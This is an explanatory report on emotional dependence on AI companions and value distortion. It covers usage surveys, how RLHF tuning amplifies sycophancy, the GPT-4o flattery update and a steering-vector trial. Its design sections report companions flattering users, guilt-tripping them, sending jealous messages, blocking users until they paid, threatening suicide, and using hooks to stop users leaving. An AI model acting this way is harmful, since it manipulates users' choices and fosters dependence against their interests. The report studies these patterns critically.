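# Emotional dependence on AI companions and the distortion of values through misuse of AI

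## What AI companions are and how the harms are defined

An AI companion is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The term covers both products built solely for that purpose and general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that many people use in the same way. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, uses "AI companionship" as an umbrella term for simulated relationships, including personal advice, emotional support and role-play.

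*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies that report better moods and less loneliness among users of AI companions, and others that warn of emotional dependence and withdrawal from human company. Another worry is that users who ask companions moral questions may adopt answers that do not fit their own values. Users also share information that could harm them if others read it.

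### From ELIZA to general chatbots

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, used a template to split the sentence around it, swapped the pronouns and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. A complaint about a brother could come back as a question about the brother. When it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it because she wanted privacy.

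Eugenia Kuyda turned this kind of conversation into a consumer product when she launched Replika in 2017. She had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. Replika gives each user one lasting character, with a name and an avatar, that can act as a friend or partner. The company reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Character.AI, which two former Google engineers opened to the public in 2022, lets users write their own characters and talk to other people's. Both services now run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation and so don't need stock replies.

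OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a general assistant, and people soon began talking to it about their personal problems. In 2023, Snapchat added a chatbot called My AI to its users' chat lists. A companion today may be an app with a single character, a platform with many characters, a chatbot inside a social network, or a general assistant that someone also uses for spreadsheets.

Product labels and users' stated purposes are both poor guides to how people use chatbots. In a survey of Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. Of those who chose another main reason, 47.8% had at least one conversation with companion-like engagement. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study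 of how companion and assistant uses overlap, recruited 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, treating the two products as comparable from the start. Defining AI companions by use fits these findings better than defining them by product. Chinese regulators have also defined the services they regulate by function, as AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users.

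### Who uses them

Before running their experiment, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults whose demographic make-up matched the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while 5% used AI designed for companionship. The 68% is most likely a share of the people who had used AI for these purposes, since they made up only 33% of the sample. The odds of using AI this way fell by about 2% with each year of age, or by roughly a third over twenty years. Heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have done so.

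A second British survey produced a much higher figure for dedicated products. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* and found that 20.2% had used a companion such as Replika or Character.AI at least once. Most of them were light users. Nearly a third had tried one only once or twice, and 7.6% (about 1.5% of the whole sample) used one daily. Of those who used any chatbot weekly, 31% used it for personal and emotional support. Their estimates of companion use are probably too high, because Enock and Margetts recruited through an online panel in which 92.7% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% nationally in an Ipsos poll they cite.

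American figures are lower. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey from February 2026, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Age again made a large difference, with 20% and 7% among adults under 30 and 2% and 1% among those 65 and over. The British figure is about three times Pew's figure for emotional support, but the two are hard to compare because Kirk and colleagues put companionship, social interaction and support into one category, which Pew split. Another national survey of US adults, cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, put companionship alone at 16%.

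Company data measure the share of conversations rather than the share of people. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", meaning that the user sought support, advice or company. Someone who opens Claude thirty times for work and once for comfort would count as a companion user in a survey of people, but only one of their 31 conversations would count as affective.

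Surveys of young people vary even more. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on the newest, a Gallup online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of 5,500 US students by The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. The students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in the charity's own programmes, so they may not resemble students elsewhere. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) presents a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children. Two older US surveys are still widely used: Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), for which Pew surveyed teenagers in autumn 2025.

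| Survey | Respondents | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Gault | Aged 15–22, 16 countries | As a companion | 33% |
| Gallup, in Gault | Aged 15–22, 16 countries | For advice | 68% |
| Jed Foundation, in NPR | US students aged 9–17 | For schoolwork, and also for company or when distressed | Nearly two-thirds |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US AI users aged 9–17 | To discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% |
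| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teens aged 13–17 | Any use of an AI companion, ever | 72% |
| Pew Research Center | US teens aged 13–17 | For emotional support or advice | 12% |

The last two rows describe the same age group in the same country in the same year, but their figures are not interchangeable. A teenager who once tried a companion app out of curiosity belongs in the 72% but may well not belong in Pew's 12%. In the Gallup data, most people with an AI companion also had a strong in-person friendship. Among all respondents, 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one such friendship, so at least about 26% had both.

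### Emotional dependence

A person is emotionally dependent on an AI if they rely on it for comfort or self-worth, keep doing so when it brings little benefit, and become distressed when they lose access. All three criteria matter, because people often use the term "emotional dependence" when one is missing.

People can use AI regularly, as they would a search engine, without being emotionally dependent on it. Confusing frequent use with dependence is the most common mistake. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 42% of children who used AI every day expected a month without it to be somewhat or very hard, but most did not, and the 42% may include many who were thinking of homework. Regular use also doesn't show that people enjoy it. A later survey from the same organisation, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), found that 47% of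 teenagers used AI weekly in their free time, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot".

Attachment is a bond in which the person values the companion and misses it. The usual sign is separation distress, meaning sadness or anxiety when contact ends. Both the user's self-disclosure (sharing personal facts or feelings) and relationship-seeking by the model contribute to this bond. Kirk and colleagues describe relationship-seeking as a mixture of human-like cues (humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience) and relationship-building behaviour, such as signs of personal investment in the user. Attachment can be healthy. Kirk and colleagues point out that novelty also wears off in long human relationships, while the attachment deepens and continues to benefit people. Distress at losing a companion is therefore a sign of attachment, but it indicates dependence only when the person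 has mostly stopped benefiting from the companion.

Addiction is narrower and more severe than emotional dependence. Psychologists separate "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two normally rise and fall together, but in addiction to drugs or gambling, wanting no longer matches liking, and the person pursues the activity despite damage to health or livelihood. Kirk and colleagues call such cases rare and describe a milder, more common pattern in which an activity crowds out sleep, exercise or time with other people. Emotional dependence requires that a person's desire for the companion exceed its benefit to them, but doesn't require such severe damage, so a person can be dependent on a companion without being addicted.

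### Value distortion

Value distortion is a change in what a person judges right, wrong or worthwhile that they would not endorse on reflection. The condition about reflection is needed because people often change their minds for good reasons. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after a chatbot lays out the arguments on both sides, and who would stand by the decision after hearing it criticised, has changed her values without distortion. Someone who comes to think a betrayal was admirable because a chatbot praised it every evening for a month probably has not reflected on it at all.

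That praise is an instance of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the situation justify. One suspected source is the preference model, which developers train on people's choices between replies and then use to score the chatbot's replies during its training. Some researchers also use the term disempowerment potential for the risk that a conversation leads a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. This is broader than value distortion, since a false belief about a neighbour can do harm without changing the user's values.

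The definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a person would endorse on reflection. Researchers have to infer distortion from signs such as later regret or a judgment that hardens after one-sided agreement. The opportunity for distortion is easier to establish. In Enock and Margetts's survey, a quarter of weekly chatbot users had "deep and meaningful" conversations with a chatbot at least occasionally, a category whose examples included religion and morality. On personal relationships, 38% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat, compared with 63% to 70% on matters such as health and law.

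### Misuse and privacy breach

Misuse is the use of an AI by its provider, an outsider or the user in a way that works against the user's interests or harms others. This definition depends on the effects of the use, so a company can misuse a companion without intending harm.

Provider misuse happens through design and business practice. *Playing Games with My Heart* evaluated five popular companion apps and found game-like rewards and substantial dark patterns, which are design features that steer people into choices against their own interests. Simulated affection becomes misuse when the provider exploits a user's bond with the companion to keep her talking or paying longer than is good for her. Simulated affection alone is not misuse, since a user who wants a role-played partner gets what she asked for.

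Outsiders are people with no legitimate part in the conversation, such as a thief who opens someone's account or a fraudster who runs a companion persona to extract money. Users can also use a companion in ways that harm themselves, such as pressing it to approve a plan to stop taking medication, or that harm others, such as having it write messages to wear down a former partner. The remedies depend on who causes the harm. A regulator can forbid a manipulative design and an engineer can lock out a thief, but neither step does much to stop a user who wants help with bullying.

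A privacy breach is the exposure, sale or reuse of what a user told an AI, in violation of the terms under which the user shared it. A provider that promises confidentiality and then passes the chats to advertisers has committed a breach, even if no one hacked it. The terms are hard to establish because a user's understanding of a written policy can differ from the policy itself. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 71% of children correctly thought that chatbots might use what they typed for training, but only 24% were sure of it.

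### An invented case

Ruta, an invented user, is thirty-one and has just moved to a new city for work. She opens a general chatbot to draft a complaint to her landlord, and one evening she adds that she is lonely. The replies are warm, and over the next weeks she tells it things she has told nobody, about her drinking and her sister's debts. By the fourth month she talks to the chatbot every night, although she enjoys it less than she did, and when an update changes its tone she is miserable for days. She has begun to ask it what she owes her family. It replies that she owes her sister nothing, and she stops taking her sister's calls, which she would have thought cruel a year earlier. Then a stranger gets into her account and posts the chats, and her sister reads them.

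Each claim about these harms needs its own evidence. Surveys can show that people confide in AI, but not how this affects them. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend but, as Gault reports, could not tell whether the loneliness came first. To learn whether a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow them for weeks. They also need separate evidence on whether attached users defer to chatbots on moral questions more than other users do, and on how often chats leak.

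The harms can also occur without the chain. One sycophantic reply might sway a user who feels nothing for the chatbot, and a leak can expose someone who confided once. The full chain must be rarer than any of its parts. If half of the users who confided became attached, half of those deferred to the chatbot's moral advice, and half of those suffered a leak, one in eight of the users who confided would go through the whole chain, as Ruta did. These proportions are invented, like Ruta, and the true ones may be far smaller.

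## How training and product design reward attachment and flattery

Training and product design can make a chatbot as warm and agreeable as Ruta's. Developers tune chatbots on people's judgments of their replies, and people often favour replies that agree with them. Companies that run companion apps earn more through subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising when users stay longer, and they can design their products to keep users longer.

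### Training on human approval

After its first round of training, a language model can only continue text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it on examples of good replies and then tune it toward replies that people approve of, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The tuning starts with raters. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and developers collect many such choices. They then train a preference model, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two replies matches, as nearly as possible, how often people chose one over the other:

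P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns a gap of any size into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

In the last step, the chatbot writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that without a limit, the chatbot would end up giving the single top-scoring reply every time. Even a reply that 49% of raters preferred would disappear. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot drifts from the model they started with. A large weight on this penalty, called β, keeps the chatbot close to its starting behaviour, while a small one lets the scores dominate.

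Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact solution to this trade-off. The tuned chatbot produces each reply with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). (Their own β is the inverse of the one here, so in their paper a larger β means stronger tuning.)

### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot has only two possible replies, one that flatters her and one that asks how her sister might see it. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering reply, the score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.405/0.1) ≈ 57. A chatbot that gave the two replies equally often before tuning would then flatter the user about 98% of the time.

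The result depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the chatbot would flatter 60% of the time, matching the raters. Smaller values raise the raters' odds to the power 1/β, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes tuning that raises them to the 10th or 100th power. At β = 0.1, a 52% majority among raters produces flattery 69% of the time.

The effect of tuning also depends on the starting odds. If the untuned model flattered only 10% of the time, the same tuning would bring it to about 86%. If the untuned model never gives a certain reply, the tuned model won't either, however much raters like it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) found that very lopsided starting odds can make a tuned model drop minority preferences altogether, and observed this in two small models.

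The example is simplified. The 60% figure is invented, and on some prompts raters may well score flattery lower. Real chatbots can give many possible replies, which also differ in accuracy, length and tone. Preference models predict raters' choices imperfectly, and training usually stops before reaching the exact solution.

Shapira and colleagues drop the restriction to two replies. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a user's false belief, and show that tuning increases it when agreeing replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. The shift is larger when the model was more undecided beforehand, so a model that is nearly certain of the right answer hardly changes. Models are probably less certain about what someone owes a sister than about arithmetic, which would leave personal advice more exposed. Strong tuning also gives extra weight to the highest scores, so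 a few agreeing replies with extreme scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. In their experiments, score gaps between agreeing and correcting replies were common, and the direction of the gap predicted whether tuning made the model more or less sycophantic. They also derive the smallest change to the scores that would stop sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty on agreement.

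### The GPT-4o update

Companies usually combine several scores in training, and they can balance them badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had limited sycophancy.

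OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the clicks, so the episode fits the theory well but doesn't show how much of the flattery came from user approval.

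### What users approve of

Flattery matters more because users tend to rate the conversations most likely to harm them favorably. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A classifier flagged those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average, whether the risk was to users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The pattern held across subject areas.

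Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the risky part. The data also can't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Still, if people noticed and disliked risky replies, the ratings should have been lower.

Approval fell well below average in one group, users whose transcripts contained signs that their value judgments or actions had already gone wrong. Many of these users expressed regret. Approval stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. People who believe something false usually don't know it, so developers can't detect the problem from their ratings.

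Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would correct for this. From 3,600 synthetic conversations, they kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, such as a direct verdict on a moral question the user had left to the AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then picked the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger samples of the 32. If the model had penalised disempowering replies, they would have become rarer among the selected replies as the samples grew, but their share did not change substantially.

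In terms of the worked example, the average score gap was close to zero. The preference model did not reproduce the slant in users' ratings, but it did not reliably protect against it either. The prompts were artificial, though, and the model that graded the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. Developers also now train on data other than human feedback, including synthetic data that they generate from written principles.

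Newer chatbots do more to encourage users to bond with them. Kirk and colleagues ran 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 through 100 test prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). Training on approval could explain the rise, but so could deliberate decisions to give chatbots friendlier personalities.

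### Product design

Companies also decide what a companion remembers, what it looks and sounds like, and whether it can send the first message. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Six had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

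Several participants valued their companion's memory. One woman felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned days or weeks before. But when Kirk and colleagues gave only some participants' chatbots access to earlier chats, it made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them. Users may feel close to a chatbot for other reasons and attribute this to memory, or memory may take longer than the trial's four weeks to matter. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

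There is less evidence about the effect of voice. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, cite earlier research linking human-like agents, including those with voices or avatars, to greater disclosure, trust and compliance. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but kept going back because its animated characters waved their hands and moved their mouths when they talked.

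Some companions send messages unprompted. While one woman was visiting her boyfriend in another city, her companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else. Other companions appeal for care. When a student told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He began asking what was worrying it. This exchange fits work by De Freitas, presented in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, that treats companions as targets of caregiving as well as attachment.

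Participants also described companions that ended nearly every message with another question. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied conversational persistence in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* For a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion named Day, unaware at first that it had a goal for each conversation. Its persistent questions made some of them feel "pushed". When the researchers revealed Day's strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt disenchanted.

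Conflict can also bring in money. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that blocked her when they argued. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back, and then had to pay for more. In the most extreme case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave it, and she became afraid to try another companion. Her companion was a user-made character modelled on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the role-play and not from any attempt to keep her as a user.

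Chen and Hiniker call designs like these relationship-based deceptive patterns. The designs exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. Sixteen volunteers, a few of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, can't show how common these patterns are. Chat excerpts also don't show whether a company asked for the behaviour or it emerged from training. But a provider can misuse AI without intending to, so it matters more whether the behaviour keeps people talking after they want to stop.

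### Pressure at the goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested this at the moment when a user tries to leave. Across three collections of conversations, users said goodbye to the chatbot in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, and the share was more than half among the most engaged users.

The researchers audited six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two coders judged the app's reply. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Across these five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it sold no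 premium add-ons at the time.

An experiment then tested the effects of such replies on 1,161 US adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Each person received, at random, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

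| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something still to tell | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
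| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The most effective was a hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed about six times as long, mainly out of curiosity. Under every tactic, some of the extra messages came from angry people telling the chatbot off, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely.

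In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on an established bond. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but didn't change enjoyment.

The extra time was short, at 82 seconds for the hook. Participants were told when to say goodbye, and each had only one conversation. The experiments show that these replies delay people's departure, but they can't show that the delays lead to emotional dependence.

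The figures on quitting suggest that the market may not solve the problem. Needy or coercive replies put people off the app, but the hook did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A company that compared farewells by time spent and users lost would therefore pick the hook. Users do have some defence. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, announcing a 2026 talk by De Freitas, reports that curiosity holds people less when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

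### Warmth as something users want

Defenders of warm chatbots can reply that users want warmth and can benefit from it. De Freitas and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which companions eased loneliness by making people feel heard. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, thought his companion was well worth $40 because it seemed to share his experience and helped his mental health. Another sent her companion a photo while travelling alone. It told her it had eaten nearby, and although she knew this was made up, she stopped feeling lonely.

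User feedback also contains useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer who ignored these ratings would miss faults. Its first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes supportiveness as a desirable quality that can have unintended side effects. Sharma and colleagues accept that people might rate disempowering conversations highly because of a lasting human wish to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

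This is a good defence of warmth, but it does little to justify the farewell tactics. The people in those experiments had already said goodbye, and the replies that kept them there did not make the conversation more enjoyable. Flourish's record in the audit also suggests that a companion can offer support without trying to keep users from leaving.

In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found that people liked moderately relationship-seeking chatbots best but did not find relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful than reserved ones. Early ratings also overstated how engaging people would find relationship-seeking chatbots later. Developers who tune chatbots on reactions to single replies are therefore likely to build in more warmth than users would choose after a few weeks.

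## How repeated use becomes dependence

People tend to like a warm chatbot most when they first use it, but their desire to return to it can grow even as they enjoy it less. In the usual account of dependence, people first find comfort in the chatbot, then confide in it, then use it out of habit, and finally reach this stage. Interviews support the early steps, and the best evidence on the last step comes from a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

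### From comfort to habit

Yunhao Yuan of Aalto University and colleagues interviewed 18 active users of AI companions, who often said they started while lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. The relationships seemed to follow the stages of close human ones, with emotional reliance gradually deepening, according to the Finnish research institute HIIT's account of the work, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites an earlier study in which users' trust and self-disclosure grew over time. It cites another in which Replika users could form attachment bonds when they were distressed and isolated and the companion gave them support and security.

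Self-disclosure probably strengthens the habit. A user who has told a companion about her job, her family and last week's argument can continue the conversation without explaining the background, while a friend who missed those conversations would need the explanation. Harvard D3 describes a study of 14 Replika users who had made the companion part of their daily routines, at lunch or before bed.

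Some companions also talk down the other people a user could turn to. When the parents of one of Chen and Hiniker's participants did not support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. Another participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational harms from AI companions, describes users at this stage, who turned to companions more and more for reassurance and suffered when the AI's behaviour changed. When one user confided that his wife was cheating on him, the companion asked for his name. Another felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to.

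Harvard D3 lists four signs by which psychologists recognise an attachment: people try to stay close to the other party, feel distress when separated from it, seek it out for comfort under stress, and draw enough security from it to cope on their own. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that all four appear in the use of AI companions. The last sign, the ability to cope alone, best separates healthy attachment from dependence. A user who draws this security from a companion should become better able to manage without it, whereas a dependent user finds that increasingly hard.

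### Stumbling into AI support

Many people who confide in a chatbot never planned to. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare the process to how a friendship forms at work. Someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague who provoked it. The chatbot responds sympathetically, and the next conversation is a little more personal. A chatbot is also available at any hour, and telling it something embarrassing carries none of the social risk of telling a friend.

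Shi and colleagues argue that emotional encounters with AI are path-dependent, meaning earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. A good experience raises the user's opinion of what AI can do for her, so she is more likely to choose it the next time she is upset. Friends are sometimes busy or distracted, and the contrast with AI makes going back to them feel harder. She may also put less effort into those friendships and get less practice at asking people for help.

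The main evidence is a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days, and said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those told to talk about personal matters, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to talk about anything, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who stuck to non-personal topics. The free-choice group's result fits particularly well with the idea that people stumble into dependence, since nobody had asked them to confide in the AI.

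Participants stated these preferences in answer to a question and may not act on them. The trial also shows only that preferences shifted during the month. Path dependence would require the shift to last or reinforce itself after the daily conversations stop.

### The steering-vector trial

Kirk and colleagues controlled how warm each chatbot was with a steering vector, an adjustment to a language model's internal calculations. A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers assembled almost 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a reserved one. They then trained one list of numbers, v, so that adding it to the activations made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the reserved reply more likely. In the trial, they applied it at a single layer of Llama-3.1-70B,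 an open model from Meta:

new activations = old activations + λv

The multiplier λ sets the dose. The trial used doses of −1 (the most reserved), −0.5, 0 (the model's normal behavior), 0.5 and 1 (the most relationship-seeking). A separate study with 297 people confirmed that users noticed the differences and that the chatbot stayed coherent.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon them. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style halfway through, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

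The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, settings just outside the trial's range. People with warmer chatbots therefore probably received more flattery too, and the trial doesn't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

The researchers enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a dose, a topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy debates) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Of these participants, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. Another 1,506 people had one session and then no contact with the chatbot for a month.

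After every conversation, participants rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, as a measure of liking. To measure wanting, the study had them rate each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table compares the two warm doses with the two reserved ones. Health scores are in standard deviations (SD), and all other results are in points on a 0–100 scale.

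| Outcome | Warm minus reserved | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (no clear difference) | Stable |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm chatbots |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm chatbots |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 | Rose with emotional topics compared with policy |
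| Seeing the AI as a friend | +14.48 | Settled after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | Compared after adjusting for answers at the start |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Compared after adjusting for scores at the start |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) | Compared after adjusting for scores at the start |

Engagement ratings for the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings for the reserved chatbots rose by 0.19 points a session. The gap between them narrowed, and more than half of the change came from people becoming more engaged by the reserved chatbots, which had seemed dull at first.

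Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all doses. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. At the same time, their sense of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week. This combination is more worrying than the fading novelty, because in a healthy relationship, people who miss someone more usually also feel closer to them.

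Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship both peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), as engagement did. Both were lower at λ = 1, possibly because the chatbot's displays of emotion put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already approaching the level with the strongest effects.

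Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took time and earned no extra pay. About 44% accepted, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 points against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Overall, people with warm chatbots did not say goodbye significantly more often than people with reserved ones, because those with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye unusually often. Some of those goodbyes may have been out of politeness.

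Right after a conversation, warm chatbots raised people's mood by 2.53 points more than reserved ones did. This advantage shrank over the month, and warm chatbots made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as more a missed opportunity than direct harm, since the emotional group did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once.

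### Odds ratios and the number needed to harm

Averages can hide people who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted separate trends in liking and wanting the chatbot for each participant. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more while wanting it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence is forming.

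The 23.0% includes everyone who came to want the chatbot more and like it less, however small either change was. In total, 68.2% of participants came to want it more and 41.1% came to like it less. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both by chance. The actual share is lower, so wanting and liking mostly moved together, and the 23.0% is not a count of people who became dependent.

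The comparison between doses is more informative because the researchers assigned the doses at random. Warm chatbots multiplied the odds of the dependency pattern by 1.28 (the odds ratio). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 28% increase in the odds doesn't mean that the share of people affected is 28% higher.

Suppose that 21% of people with a reserved chatbot show the pattern, a figure chosen for illustration. Their odds are 0.21/0.79 ≈ 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 for people with a warm chatbot, and converting back gives 0.340/1.340, or about 25.4%. The number needed to harm, a measure from medicine, is the number of people who must be exposed for one more of them to be affected:

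number needed to harm = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed) = 1 / (0.254 − 0.210) ≈ 23

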